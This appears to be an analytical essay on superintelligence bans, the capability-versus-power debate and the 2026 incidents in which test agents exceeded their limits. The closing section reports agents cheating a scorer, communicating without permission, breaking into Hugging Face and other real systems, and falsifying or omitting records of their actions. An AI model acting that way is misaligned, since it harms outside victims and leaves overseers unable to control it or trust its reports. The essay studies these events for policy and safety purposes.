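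An AI system can be a tool as long as it doesn't combine autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is very capable, but only at Go. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre counts these among the least problematic systems. He would also allow systems that combine two of the properties, such as a capable, general oracle that only answers questions, but he expects them to need much more careful management. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt its owner, and contrasts it with a pet tiger.

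People are effective because they have all three properties, and Aguirre thinks a machine that also had them could replace people wholesale. The combination would also remove several ordinary means of control. A system that only advises needs somebody to act on its advice, a narrow system can't make plans outside its field, and people can outwit a weak one.

The oracle is the doubtful case because, as Armstrong argued in 2012, an adviser that never acts can still steer people who are unable to check its plans. Because all three properties come in degrees, companies can also approach the line gradually. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were fairly autonomous, fairly general and good at programming, though not at the level of the best humans in every field. Aguirre asks for "enormous care" with systems near the threshold, but a law requiring care is harder to write than a prohibition.

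### What would keep a tool a tool

Aguirre requires people to be closely involved in what a tool does and to make the important decisions themselves. If a tool does act by itself, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. The guarantee must include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as makers of other safety-critical equipment already provide. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply such figures, so the more autonomous tools in his programme depend on the same unfinished science as guaranteed safe AI, but tools that leave the decisions to people can be built before that science is finished.

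He also suggests joining many components into a larger system that is both general and capable, with people able to follow how the parts work together. This is close to Drexler's collection of services. But Drexler expected someone to build dangerous agents unless others prevented it, and Aguirre proposes legal measures to do so:

- Developers would measure and report the compute they use to train and run their models.
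- Governments would cap both uses. A cap on training limits how powerful a model becomes, and a cap on operation limits how fast it works. Manufacturers could build the caps into AI chips, much as phones have built-in security features.
- Companies whose systems are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited and controllable systems would have a safe harbour from this rule.
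- Regulation would come in tiers. Developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development and deployment, while regulators would ask less of weaker or more specialised systems.

The liability rule addresses Gwern's economic argument by making agents more expensive to sell and tools comparatively cheaper. Courts would no longer need to decide what counts as reasonable care, which the UN Panel identified as a difficulty with existing law. They would still have to establish who caused the harm, and the company might be too small to pay for it. The caps and advance approvals would therefore have to deal with the worst cases.

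Aguirre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also differ on what to restrict. The institute's draft would stop the training of new large models but let companies keep running the ones they have. Aguirre would also limit how much computation goes into running a model, and would let companies build new tools within the caps.

A reliable alignment method would remove Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for a ban, but it wouldn't satisfy Aguirre. He thinks a company with perfectly obedient AGI could absorb much of the economy and leave most people powerless, and that rival states might go to war to stop it. His argument can therefore appeal to people who regard alignment as an engineering problem, though they would still have to accept that limiting development is the right remedy for concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry more about such power than about accidents, but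 they don't accept that remedy.

Aguirre asks whether people can manage AI tools and answers "maybe." He says they probably can while the tools remain comparable to the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing. Companies have released more capable models since.

### From a statement to a bill

Support for a prohibition became much more visible in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed. According to Scher and colleagues, it calls for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public clearly supports building it. People could sign the statement without agreeing on chip inspections or research bans.

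Andrea Miotti has argued for a treaty since at least 2023. He now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for human control of advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes the case on national security grounds. Miotti writes that international security rests on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, whereas superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. He names former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen among those who called for a prohibition in autumn 2025.

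Miotti thinks governments can monitor a ban because large data centres are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti expects monitoring to become harder as algorithms and chips improve, so he wants governments to act soon. He also points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That precedent is only partly encouraging because, as Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the nonproliferation treaty. A ban on superintelligence would have to be more effective than that treaty if a single violation could be fatal.

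In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a U.S. bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and then require companies to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

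The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty, and DeepSeek-V3 would fall between the two. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

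The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that general AI systems already matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks, so this wording might cover products already on sale. The Standard reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which would cover fewer systems. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity.

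The bills went to committee in a Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. She and Sanders repeated the call after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Ansari said action "can't wait until 2027", Common Dreams reported.

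Supporters will need to reintroduce these two bills unless both chambers pass them by early January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. President Trump could also veto them, and his administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models before release.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

A reply to Miotti in the magazine Persuasion disputes three of his premises. Intelligence is a collection of different skills, so nobody can place people and machines on a single scale. Self-improvement can't accelerate without limit, because almost every real process eventually levels off. And machines don't spontaneously develop goals of their own. On this view, those who want a ban start by assuming a machine with nearly unlimited abilities, so their conclusion that it would be dangerous is unsurprising.

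The objection about measurement does little to weaken the draft treaty, which defines superintelligence by whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The objection about goals also leaves part of the argument unanswered. Bengio and others worry that training will produce goals nobody intended, which could happen without a machine inventing goals spontaneously.

The point about self-improvement is stronger. Progress will presumably level off somewhere, and those who favour a ban have not shown that this will happen far above human ability, or that the resulting abilities would be enough to overpower everyone. Scher and colleagues say only that AI research done by AI may lead to a rapid feedback loop, and that nobody knows how far away that is. But the reply doesn't show that progress will stop at a safe level either. AlphaZero's progress at chess presumably has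 a limit, but it is well above the level of the best human player.

Those who favour a ban answer that governments can't wait for proof of danger when an error would be irreversible. Aguirre argues that if people delay building the system and the danger turns out to be small, they can still build it later and enjoy most of its benefits, but if they rush and the danger turns out to be real, they may get no second chance.

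The comparison depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if companies build now, *q* the chance if they build later, and *d* the share of the benefits lost through delay. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, waiting is better when

(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

Suppose the risk is 10% now, research would reduce it to 1%, and delay would lose 5% of the benefits. Waiting is then worth about 0.94 of the full benefits, compared with 0.90 for building now. If research doesn't reduce the risk, waiting is worth about 0.86. If the present risk is 2%, building now is worth 0.98, and even a delay that removed all the risk would be worth 0.95.

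Irreversibility therefore lowers the evidence needed to justify a ban, but some is still needed. People who put the risk at 10% and people who put it close to zero can both accept Aguirre's reasoning and still disagree about the law.

Delay can also do irreversible harm to some people. When Ansari called for a ban, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save his life. Aguirre acknowledges that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He would allow specialised medical AI, as would Scher and colleagues, so some of the research these patients are hoping for could continue. But the patients would lose any discoveries that only a more general system could have made in time.

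## Does greater capability bring power, and how quickly?

The case for a ban assumes that a capable enough system could overpower people. Narayanan and Kapoor question this by distinguishing a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what it can change in the world). They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can still withhold power from AI systems.

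### Capability and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet only modern people have the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate. A mind's power therefore depends heavily on the knowledge and tools available to it. For example, a superb chess program that can only move pieces on a board has almost no power.

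Their opponents expect a capable system to get whatever access or resources it lacks. It could persuade someone to give it access, make money and pay for help, or break into other computers. The AI Futures Project lists six of the essay's theses that it disputes, including the claim that people can control AI without aligning it.

These opponents can also use the example of our ancestors. Early humans used their abilities to invent their tools, so their capability did turn into power, though it took many thousands of years and no one was trying to prevent it. This history shows that a capable species can have little power at a given time, but not that people can permanently stop capability from turning into power.

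Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that AI competes with people who also have AI, and better AI makes those people more capable too. Chess became an exception once human partners stopped improving on the program's moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. In many others, chance limits how well anyone can do. Even the cleverest person can't expect to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. If trained people are already close to the limit, a smarter machine can't do much better.

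In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and above all when those teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They were unsure how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses, such as impatience when persuading.

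### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a public forecasting platform, for the first time. AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants had to forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, reckons he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

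The win doesn't meet the terms of the prediction. Anyone can enter the Cup, so the entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and they compete as individuals. Only some of the questions are geopolitical. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its writer works with an AI forecasting company and now thinks AI is close to human performance.

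Metaculus runs a stricter test that compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for people? |
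|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), show the professionals ahead of the bots by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

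This test meets most of the prediction's terms. The people are trained, they count as a team, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, notes that professionals use language models too. But the questions cover sport, business and science as well as geopolitics. The bots have yet to win a season, so the prediction has held so far.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on another test, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and says the results fit parity better than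 they fit AI being ahead.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objections in its *Not So Fast* are reasonable. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although earlier experiments found that teams do better. One of the harder questions was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which has little to do with geopolitics. Some systems may also copy the market. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, clearly beat those prices.

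If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit set by chance, the bots' scores should level off near zero even as their underlying models improve. If AI is passing the human level on its way up, the bots should soon pull ahead. Two close seasons can't distinguish these possibilities. A continuing tie would also be hard to interpret, because the human team's accuracy comes partly from AI. In one experiment with 991 people, those with an AI assistant forecast 24–28% more accurately. That supports the idea that people become more capable by using AI, though the same was once true in chess.

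For a system trying to gain power, the most useful forecasts would be conditional ones, which predict what will happen if it takes a given action. AI seems weaker at these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there still thought AIs were behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions in late 2026, and expected gradual improvement.

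The prediction also leaves out cost and speed. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A firm that can afford one expert forecast a month could instead get hundreds of equally good ones every day. That would give it an advantage over rivals without AI, even if no single forecast were better than a person's.

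### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

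The human persuaders had a strong incentive to do well, since the top four in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
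|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't help them significantly. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human persuader, depending on the group the persuader came from.

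Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

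This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, because that slowness accounted for all of the AI's advantage in text conversations. A person with an AI assistant could match the AI's volume of messages, but only by passing on the assistant's messages faster than anyone could check them.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

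Neither result meets the terms of the second prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and although giving away £1 costs them money, people often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in 2025 about an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, so they aren't changing the terms after seeing the result. Their prediction remains untested and may stay that way, because no ethics committee would let researchers talk people into seriously harming themselves.

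But an AI can gain power without persuading people to act against their own interest. Suppose an agent asks a manager for access to the company's payment system and truthfully explains that this would save her staff ten hours a week. Agreeing seems to be in her interest. If the agent leaves out a serious risk, she needs to notice the omission, and the participants in these experiments were poor at spotting false claims. So the prediction could be correct, and AI could still gain a lot of access by persuasion.

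The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. This is reassuring about elections held months later, but less so about decisions made immediately, such as when a manager has to approve a request at the end of the conversation.

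Other limits matter more in a workplace. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers by text, whereas a manager may listen more to a colleague she has known for years. She can also ask a second person to approve the request, or a second AI to argue against it. The experiments support requiring such checks, because they suggest that one person's judgment in conversation with an AI is a weak safeguard.

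### Money and intrusion

AI forecasting already makes money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. FutureSearch's 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio is probably more typical. The gains may shrink as more traders use similar systems. Another Preseen founder told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI will soon dominate prediction markets.

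In these cases the money went to the people who owned the accounts. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI mostly increases the power of whoever controls it. An agent could spend money for its own purposes only if someone gave it an account or it gained access to one. Banks and auditors already watch for employees who misuse funds, and could apply many of the same checks to agents.

Hacking differs from other routes to power because an AI system that breaks into a computer doesn't need anyone's consent. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let AI agents carry them out autonomously. They admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattacks, because they had paid too little attention to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. This is their largest concession on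 whether people can withhold power from AI. They still think specific defences can protect computers from AI attackers, as they would from human ones.

### Weak forms first

Even if capability brings power, people may have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour will appear in weak forms before strong ones. If so, AI systems would deceive their operators clumsily, causing little damage, before they could do it expertly, and people could fix the problem or restrict the systems in the meantime.

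Kapoor and Narayanan think the summer's incidents support this. The behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public reacted fiercely, although the damage was fairly small.

The evidence is real but one-sided, because people can count only the incidents they discover. Any agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the list. Developers can't infer much about undiscovered cases from the clumsiness of the known ones unless they deliberately search for hidden misconduct and find little of it.

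How quickly a capability goes from weak to strong also matters. Through the first four seasons of Metaculus's contest, the bots showed no clear sign of catching up with the professionals. By the next comparison, less than a year later, they had nearly caught up, so anyone who had judged the danger from the earlier scores would have had little warning. As recently as May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* extended past trends and found that simple bots might overtake the professionals around June 2027. The same method projected parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, but the institute announced parity four months before that date.

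A new capability can also appear in an area nobody was watching. In early December 2026, American security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption methods in response to advances in cryptography. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi warned readers that AI would gain abilities they hadn't considered. Continuity helps people much less with such surprises than with capabilities they already know to look for.

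### Research that speeds itself up

Recursive self-improvement could shorten the interval further, because each generation of AI would speed up the research behind the next.

Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so any number of them could fit within two years. Now suppose each generation also needs at least four months for something AI can't hurry, such as making chips or learning from use in the real world. The first two generations still take 12 and 6 months, but later ones take 4 months each. Progress still speeds up, but only to three generations a year.

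Much of the disagreement is about the size of this minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be large, as it was for self-driving cars. They also doubt that more research automatically means more progress, citing an analysis of over a billion citations which found that new ideas are less likely to gain recognition in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet most of the field has used the same basic design for most of a decade.

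Their argument is strong for medicine and driving, but weaker for programming and hacking. An AI can practise these skills on computers, where it can make a million attempts without hurting anyone and usually knows at once whether an attempt worked. If self-improvement mainly speeds up skills like these, AI could become very good at breaking into computers long before it could run a hospital.

Predictions about the timing vary widely. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will cross the threshold of self-improvement by 2028. A contributor to the blog Second Thoughts points to slower progress than predicted in AI 2027, a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project in which AI soon takes over its own development. By their own estimate, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, but AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much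 as they expected at that point. The 17% figure is second-hand, but it concerns the step on which their forecast most depends. A slow start doesn't rule out later acceleration, because the argument is that the largest gains come once people are no longer needed for any part of the research.

Outsiders have trouble following the pace because most of the evidence is inside the companies. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently published how the perplexity of its basic models has changed over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. But it measures capability, and shows little about how much of the research AI now does or what a model can do once a company connects it to other systems. thezvi found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less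 useful.

### What both sides agreed

In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. At the workshop that led to it, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do nearly everything faster and more cheaply than people. They also agreed that if companies build and deploy such systems within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

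The remaining question is whether and when strong AGI will arrive. The AI 2027 team thinks it will more likely than not come within ten years, after companies automate AI research. When they signed the statement, their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035, somewhat later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build it alone, because the systems would have to learn from doing real-world work. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

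The two groups also agree on several precautions:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not rely on alignment as the last line of defence.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their systems during training as well as afterwards.
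- Governments should watch for rapid improvement in secret, which could be catastrophic.

The last two matter for the continuity hypothesis because a warning helps only if people outside the company hear about it. They also show that Narayanan and Kapoor support some oversight of development, even though they want most regulation to deal with how people use AI.

Some of the shared expectations already look too cautious. Both groups thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By August 2026, Telling the Future described AI that could solve important open problems in mathematics. Both groups also expected that AI would mostly work as a tool until strong AGI arrived, and would be unable to operate on its own for long. The Hugging Face break-in suggests otherwise, since the agents involved were well short of strong AGI. Companies therefore have to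 control such systems now, whichever group is right about the date.

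## What the 2026 incidents show about control

Until 2026, people who argued about losing control of AI relied mostly on thought experiments and small laboratory studies. They can now examine dozens of cases in which agents exceeded the limits their operators had set. Most of the serious cases happened in tests of hacking skill, which developers run to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it will need on release. The agents were told to break into practice targets, and some broke into real systems.

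### An exam that reached another company

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. For each problem, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice program and bring back a hidden code. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with agents working on other problems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck set up a message board, and 93% of the problems they discussed there were among those 198.

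OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to outside investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to get the code for any problem without solving it. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so the group spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Neither the attack nor the attempts to disguise the cheating could have improved their results, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got the answer.

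The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. An employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. The state of California says the repairs still took Hugging Face's security team two weeks. Other OpenAI agents, which took no part in the attack, later gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own computers.

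Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, and only because of unusual activity on its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

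By then the attack was over. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem. Nobody knows why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time, but it would have had to know that something was wrong.

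### Other tests and other victims

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. It blamed a mistake by an outside firm that ran the tests, which had left the models connected to the internet. The Hindustan Times describes four such cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
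- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information after it had tried and failed to abort.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the same problem in its own tests. According to 80,000 Hours, it reported on 4 August that models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real targets, across 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The Institute found such actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's first three cases amount to one in 47,000 runs. The tests differed too much to treat either figure as a general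 rate of misconduct.

Some later cases did no damage outside the company. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed scripts for secretly copying email, which its agent never ran. They followed a reset, a few weeks earlier, of the agent's context (the working text an agent uses to keep track of what it has been doing). *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. The omission is more worrying than the spending, because operators who can't watch every step rely on such reports.

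People often discovered the incidents late, and it wasn't always the developer who found them.

| What happened | When | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in training used an unauthorised message board | From 12 May | An OpenAI team saw some of it in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July didn't know about it |
| OpenAI agents made about 17,000 posts on a dormant German programming wiki | May and June | Outside researchers published the case on 4 September |
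| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI on 19–20 July |
| An OpenAI agent in training got out and used an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes |

*OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode. The company said in a statement that it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting them (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It has since published several batches of incidents. The September cases all involved unreleased models and included hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). OpenAI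 rated two of the four incidents in the October batch "critical". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that months passed before the company discovered or disclosed them.

The published cases are only part of the total. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the allegations, and the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an earlier catalogue, takes 21 cases from Anthropic's own publications and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. Judging by published cases will therefore make companies that search hard and publish what they find look more dangerous than companies that do neither.

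### How far tests resemble ordinary use

OpenAI ran ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. It left out the standing instructions that keep a product on its task, a second AI that reviews risky actions, and the monitoring of agents' written reasoning. When the company later tested the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

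This is reassuring for someone who uses a few agents. But if a company runs 20,000 agents and 5% of them would attack the surrounding systems under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten that would. In July a single agent started the message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

The July tests also combined impossible problems with very large reasoning budgets, and OpenAI found that both made the agents' conduct worse. An office agent arranging a meeting faces neither, but it may have its owner's passwords and payment details, which a test agent normally lacks, so ordinary use can be riskier in other ways. A developer's most capable models spend their first months in training and testing, so the developer has to control them during that time, before anyone else can use them.

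### Negligence

Many security practitioners blame the incidents on companies' failure to take basic precautions and don't see what the agents did as a new milestone. OpenAI's own record strongly supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. According to California's complaint, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents searching for weaknesses in their test environment, and OpenAI took this for part of the test, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The complaint also says that after an outage on 4 July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed testing three days later without closer monitoring, according to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*.

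In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the negligence began with the design. In these systems, a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats, for days if nobody intervenes. He argues that language models learn to produce plausible text, and that a plausible plan can still be one no sensible person would follow. A junior engineer would know that stealing the answers defeats the purpose of a security test. Newport compares running such a system unwatched to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog, and points out that AI systems with other ways of planning, such as Tesla's driving software, have never gone rogue.

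Newport's account leaves out OpenAI's finding that attempts to probe the test environment became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training reinforced them. The agents had learned from rewards as well as from imitating text. His safer examples also do one kind of job each, so they can't replace the general agents that companies want to buy.

Negligence explains why the July attack went on for days and why its victim noticed before OpenAI did, but not why the agents went looking for another company's computers at all. The failures also weren't confined to one careless firm. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying every major laboratory had identified the same problem. This is a poor excuse, since a whole industry can be negligent, but the UK institute,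 which exists to test AI safety, had the problem too. OpenAI had also tested the isolation that failed in July, and the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws.

### Failure of alignment

Much of the AI safety community sees the incidents mainly as evidence that developers can't yet give agents the right goals. OpenAI's analysis supports part of this view. It identifies four patterns of misalignment: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The unauthorised communication became more common during training, and OpenAI thinks it came from exercises that taught agents to work in teams.

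The transcripts show that the agents often had the relevant information. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and carried on. Another stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, but when a second agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation. Stronger containment would have kept both agents in, but neither would have learned from it that another agent's message is not permission.

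According to Kapoor and Narayanan, safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make incidents more common and more damaging as capability increases. The July evidence for covert conduct is mixed. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records of an agent's actions. But the attempts that investigators saw were easy to spot, and Greenblatt reports that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

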